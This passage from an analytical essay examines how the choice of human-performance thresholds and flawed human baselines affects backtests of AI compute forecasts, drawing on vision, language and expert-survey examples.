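Even the same people can get very different scores on the same questions. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, took 960 questions about pictures from ten benchmarks and cut each to two possible answers. Their participants saw some pictures for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked. Sometimes they read the question before seeing the picture, and sometimes only afterwards. The 100 people who took part online scored as follows:

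| | Question after the picture | Question before the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the lowest human score, but only six beat the highest. On one benchmark, the gap between the best and worst conditions was 24 points.

The 81% is the fairest comparison, because a model usually has the question and the whole picture together, but it isn't the best people can do. V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, has a published human score of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants, who couldn't zoom in, got at most 60.6%, when guessing would give 50%. A model that scored 80% would be far worse than people by the published score but far better by Kang and colleagues' result.

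Readers of a benchmark paper can seldom tell which kind of human score it contains. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this type. Of these, 52 had no human score and another 28 gave one without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit.

Language tests have similar problems. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked into how researchers had measured people on SuperGLUE and SQuAD. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Machines led on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, but the comparison was unfair in several ways:

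- People usually answered a small sample of the questions, while machines answered all of them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100, or 3% of the test. They got 89% right, which with so few questions has a 95% interval of roughly 83% to 95%. The best of the leading machines scored 92.4%, well inside it.
- Some human scores came from a majority vote of five people, and others were an average of individual scores. On the first version of SQuAD, the human score was one arbitrary person's agreement with the others.
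- Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour to $23.75, and for some tasks nobody recorded it.
- Some official answers were wrong. One question about motion had "Mass of the object" marked true and "The object's mass" marked false. A machine can pick up quirks like this from its training data, but a person has no way to guess them.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, and no evidence that people were still better. They criticize the tests, so their argument has little bearing on what later models can do. But it weakens any backtest that uses the SuperGLUE human score, because a more careful human test might have moved the milestone to a larger model.

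These faults are common. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues found small or convenience samples, people and models taking different versions of a test, and scores with no stated uncertainty. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any difference between the human and machine tests, or explain why they have no human baseline.

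### Three thresholds for human-level vision

Suppose a tester wants to check a forecast of 10²¹ FLOP for image recognition. This is Cotra's lifetime anchor without the upward adjustment, scaled down to a thousandth of the brain. At least three events could count as the milestone:

- AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Its error was about three times the usual human figure, so this is a threshold for machine vision that works at all.
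- Networks got below 5.1% error in 2015. ResNet-152 stands for this threshold here.
- CLIP appeared in January 2021 and coped much better with unfamiliar kinds of picture.

Cotra's forecast assumes the methods of 2020. By then, better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to reach the older thresholds. The last two columns correct for this by assuming that the compute needed falls each year by a factor of 1.7, as Hernandez and Brown measured, or 2.5, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimated. Errors are in orders of magnitude.

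| Threshold | Training compute | Error, uncorrected | Error at 1.7 a year | Error at 2.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | +3.3 | +5.1 | +6.5 |
| 5.1% error, 2015 | 10¹⁹ FLOP | +2.0 | +3.2 | +4.0 |
| CLIP, 2021 | 10²² FLOP | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Before any correction, the forecast is 2,000 times too high with AlexNet as the milestone and ten times too low with CLIP. The correction widens the gap, because researchers had eight years to find ways to match AlexNet with less compute and almost no time to do the same for CLIP.

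The sign of the uncorrected error depends on the threshold for any forecast between 5 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Cotra's neural-network anchor is well above that range, at 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same share of the brain. Its uncorrected error is +7.7 against AlexNet, +6.4 against ResNet-152 and +3.4 against CLIP, so it was too high whichever of the three thresholds is used.

A stricter tester could reject CLIP too. Kang and colleagues tested two smaller versions of CLIP on questions with the original two to five answer choices restored. These and similar networks did no better than guessing, while people got up to 58% right. The largest CLIP might have done better. But if human-level vision means answering questions like these, the milestone probably belongs to a later, larger model, and the forecast of 10²¹ was too low by more than a factor of ten.

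Mistakes in the compute figures matter much less than the choice of threshold, because the three thresholds are 4.3 orders of magnitude apart. *Approximations in Deep Learning* (2022) lists AlexNet at 1.5 billion FLOP per picture and ResNet-50 at 4.1 billion, apparently counting each multiply-add as two operations for AlexNet and one for ResNet-50. Language researchers usually count two and vision researchers one, according to *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021). Confusing the two conventions causes an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude. Even the least certain estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Models* should be within a factor of 30, or 1.5 orders of magnitude.

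Some of that distance reflects growing compute budgets. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) found that record-setting training runs grew by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, both before and after 2016. That adds up to more than three orders of magnitude between AlexNet and CLIP. CLIP's developers could use 10²² FLOP and had little reason to find out whether 10²¹ would have been enough. A threshold that machines reach later therefore tends to have a higher compute figure, even if it isn't much harder to reach.

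### Scoring the 2016 survey

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when 32 tasks would become feasible for machines. The survey asked about dates rather than compute, but scoring it requires the same choices about thresholds. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, published the exact wording in its *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. A laundry-folding robot had to match the median employee of a clothing shop, and a running robot had to beat the fastest people over five kilometres. Other questions used a novice, a professional game tester or a team of experts as the standard.

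Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened within six and a half years, compared with the roughly nine that the forecasts implied. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, also found no overall bias, with six milestones happening before the experts' median date and six after.

The two scorers disagreed at first about speech. Alexander had planned to mark transcription as not achieved, believing that machines had to equal the best human transcribers. Levermore pointed out that the standard in the question was "as well as a typical human can", and thought OpenAI's Whisper met it. Alexander agreed, but Alexander's article still marks transcription as achieved in 2022 in the first table and not achieved in the next two. The article's summary of the question also leaves out the word "typical" and the requirement to cope with noise.

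Both omissions matter. A "typical" human is an easier standard than the transcribers IBM chose, but earlier recognisers did worst in noise. In De Oliveira and colleagues' 2026 test, a later version of Whisper made less than half as many errors in noise as ordinary listeners, which supports Levermore on that point. The test doesn't settle the question for the full range of accents.

Another dispute was about what help a system could have. The survey asked when a system would learn to sort long lists of numbers "without being given the form of the solution", and when one would write a Python program that sorts a list, given only a definition of a sorted list and a few examples of quicksort, a standard sorting method, at work. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought language models shouldn't count, because their training data included sorting programs written by humans. Levermore took "given"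 to mean what the system receives with the task, and marked the Python milestone as achieved. On the first milestone, Stein-Perlman accepted Levermore's verdict, which relied on a system that was not a language model.

This dispute could greatly change the result of a compute backtest. A small network built only to sort might need very little training. A general language model can take 10²³ FLOP or more, nearly all of it used to learn things unrelated to sorting. The tester has to decide whether to count all of that compute toward one milestone.

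The survey also defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to, but Levermore could only check what labs had done publicly. The researchers had given a 90% chance that by then a machine could beat the best players at Angry Birds. No machine had, but no major lab seems to have tried seriously. Levermore's rough guess was a 40 to 50% chance that labs could have achieved two of four neglected milestones, including this one, with a year's effort.

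A few such judgements can noticeably change the overall score. Levermore used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Levermore changed two verdicts, which raised the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21 and removed about a third of their advantage over someone who always said 50%. One of the two was about the video game StarCraft. DeepMind's program could beat 99.8% of players, but the question required beating the best.

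### Choosing the threshold afterwards

Cannell's model, which relates ability to total training compute, puts human-level vision at around 2024, give or take three years. That is nine years too late if the milestone was the 2015 result on ImageNet, but just about within that margin if it was CLIP in January 2021.

Cannell had a good reason to choose CLIP, since later tests had shown that the networks of 2015 relied on brittle features. But Cannell made the choice in 2022, knowing when each network had appeared and how much compute it used. It's hard to know whether the same evidence would have seemed as persuasive if the model had predicted 2015. Of the three vision thresholds, only the 5.1% error rate was published as a human score before a network beat it.

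People also tend to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is often called the AI effect. Cannell describes how people who thought the human brain was exceptional could point first to planning ahead, as in chess, then to recognising patterns, and then to language, as machines managed each in turn.

Replacing each milestone that machines reach with a harder one biases a backtest towards finding forecasts too low, because the observed compute then always comes from the newest and largest models. The compute used in record training runs grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so choosing a milestone reached five years later can add two orders of magnitude to the observed figure.

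Choosing a harder test is justified when there is evidence that machines can do well on the old one without the skill it was meant to measure, but not merely because a machine passed it. Declerck and colleagues describe programs that were supposed to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Some did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because words like "not" in the second often gave the answer away. They also cite a test of BART, a language model, on general-knowledge questions. Its accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% on questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

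### The case against strict thresholds

A strict enough threshold can postpone a milestone for ever. Human scores improve with more effort, as they did in transcription, and the best score tends to rise as more people take the test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) considered requiring a machine to match the best person in a sample, but preferred the 99th percentile, partly because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

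Requiring a machine to succeed wherever people do is even less workable. Kang and colleagues compared each model with the majority answer of people who had read the question first and taken their time. The strong models made mistakes of their own, though they rarely all missed the same question. A model could therefore beat people by a wide margin and still fail this requirement. People would also fail if they had to succeed wherever a model does, since every model got at least 32 questions right that the majority got wrong.

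The strictest thresholds cover all human work. Respondents to Grace's survey gave a median date of 2061 for when machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 2138 for when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. According to Alexander, Grace regarded these as two ways of asking the same question. A respondent who is thinking about the last and hardest job to automate will naturally give a later date.

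Strict thresholds also keep high forecasts from being tested. If no machine has reached the milestone, we can't use the record to show that a forecast was too high. Someone defending a forecast of 10³⁵ FLOP can always reply that existing machines don't really see or understand.

The threshold should depend on what the forecast is about. Cotra's brain estimates describe an ordinary adult, so paid transcribers are a better standard for them than the best transcriber IBM could find. A forecast of when machines will outperform the best specialists should use the stricter standard.

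### Fixing a threshold in advance

Forecasters can guard against choosing a convenient threshold by writing it down in advance. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage did this when he forecast, with 60% confidence, that speech recognition would be "essentially solved" by the end of 2017. He defined this as machines beating people on most recognised benchmarks, for example seven out of ten suggested by experts. When the time came, he marked the forecast false without consulting any experts, because it seemed clearly false "for a broad sense" of human level. The verdict was probably right, but he didn't reach it using the threshold he had written down.

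For a threshold set in advance to be useful, forecasters therefore have to specify who will judge the result and how, as well as the score. They should also specify what happens if the test turns out to be faulty. In 2019, Hestness and colleagues set a target of 5% error on ImageNet. Seven years later, Volkov and colleagues relabelled the validation images and judged about 12% of the official labels wrong.

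Nobody can fix a threshold in advance for something that has already happened. The closest substitute is a standard that researchers published before the result. Another is to have people choose the milestones without knowing the compute figures, as Cannell's imagined committee could have done.

### Using a range or a curve

A tester can also report the result for every reasonable threshold. In the vision example, the uncorrected error of the lifetime forecast runs from −1.0 to +3.3 orders of magnitude, so image recognition doesn't show whether the forecast was too high or too low. The neural-network forecast is too high at every threshold, by 3.4 to 7.7 orders of magnitude. A range is only informative if its thresholds fit the forecast. A tester interested only in when models matched human performance would leave out AlexNet, which narrows the lifetime range to −1.0 to +2.0.

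Fitting a whole performance curve avoids relying on a single score. It also lets a tester convert a disagreement about people into a difference in compute. For example, human top-5 error on ImageNet was 12.0% for the less practised annotator and 2.4% for the two annotators' best answers combined, which is a factor of five. The learning curves from Hestness and colleagues give a rough idea of what that factor is worth:

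1. Top-5 error falls as the number of pictures to the power of 0.488, so dividing it by five takes 5^(1/0.488) ≈ 27 times as many pictures.
2. The size of the network grows as the number of pictures to the power of 0.57, and compute per picture grows in proportion to the size of the network.
3. Compute for one pass through the data therefore rises by a factor of 27^1.57, or about 180.

The choice between these two human scores changes the result by about 2.2 orders of magnitude. If the forecast is a curve, the tester can compare it with real networks at every error rate and see where the forecast starts to go wrong. But a curve for ImageNet errors covers only ImageNet, so it can't show how much more compute a network needs to handle unfamiliar pictures.

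### Combining many tests

Epoch AI's capabilities index, the maintained version of the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, reduces the importance of any single test. A tester can use it to plot training compute against a general measure of ability. The tester still needs a human threshold, though. Placing people on the scale requires human scores on the underlying benchmarks, and many of those scores are missing or unreliable. A single number is also a poor guide to narrow abilities such as vision.

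Burnell and colleagues propose testing ten faculties separately, including perception, memory and reasoning, with questions that developers haven't seen. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of people that the system outperforms, so nobody would have to choose a single cut-off. A forecaster could then give one compute estimate for the median person and another for the 99th percentile. Good enough tests are still largely missing for some faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition.

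Romero and colleagues put the questions themselves on a human scale. The level of a question is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly, and B sets the size of each step. If B is 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Since nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, a language model estimates p from the results of whoever did take the test, along with details such as their age and education. Romero and colleagues checked this method by predicting the results of a full sample from part of it, and the best version had small errors. That is encouraging, but the samples came from existing tests such as international school assessments. The step from those samples to the whole world is much larger, and they had no worldwide results to check it against.
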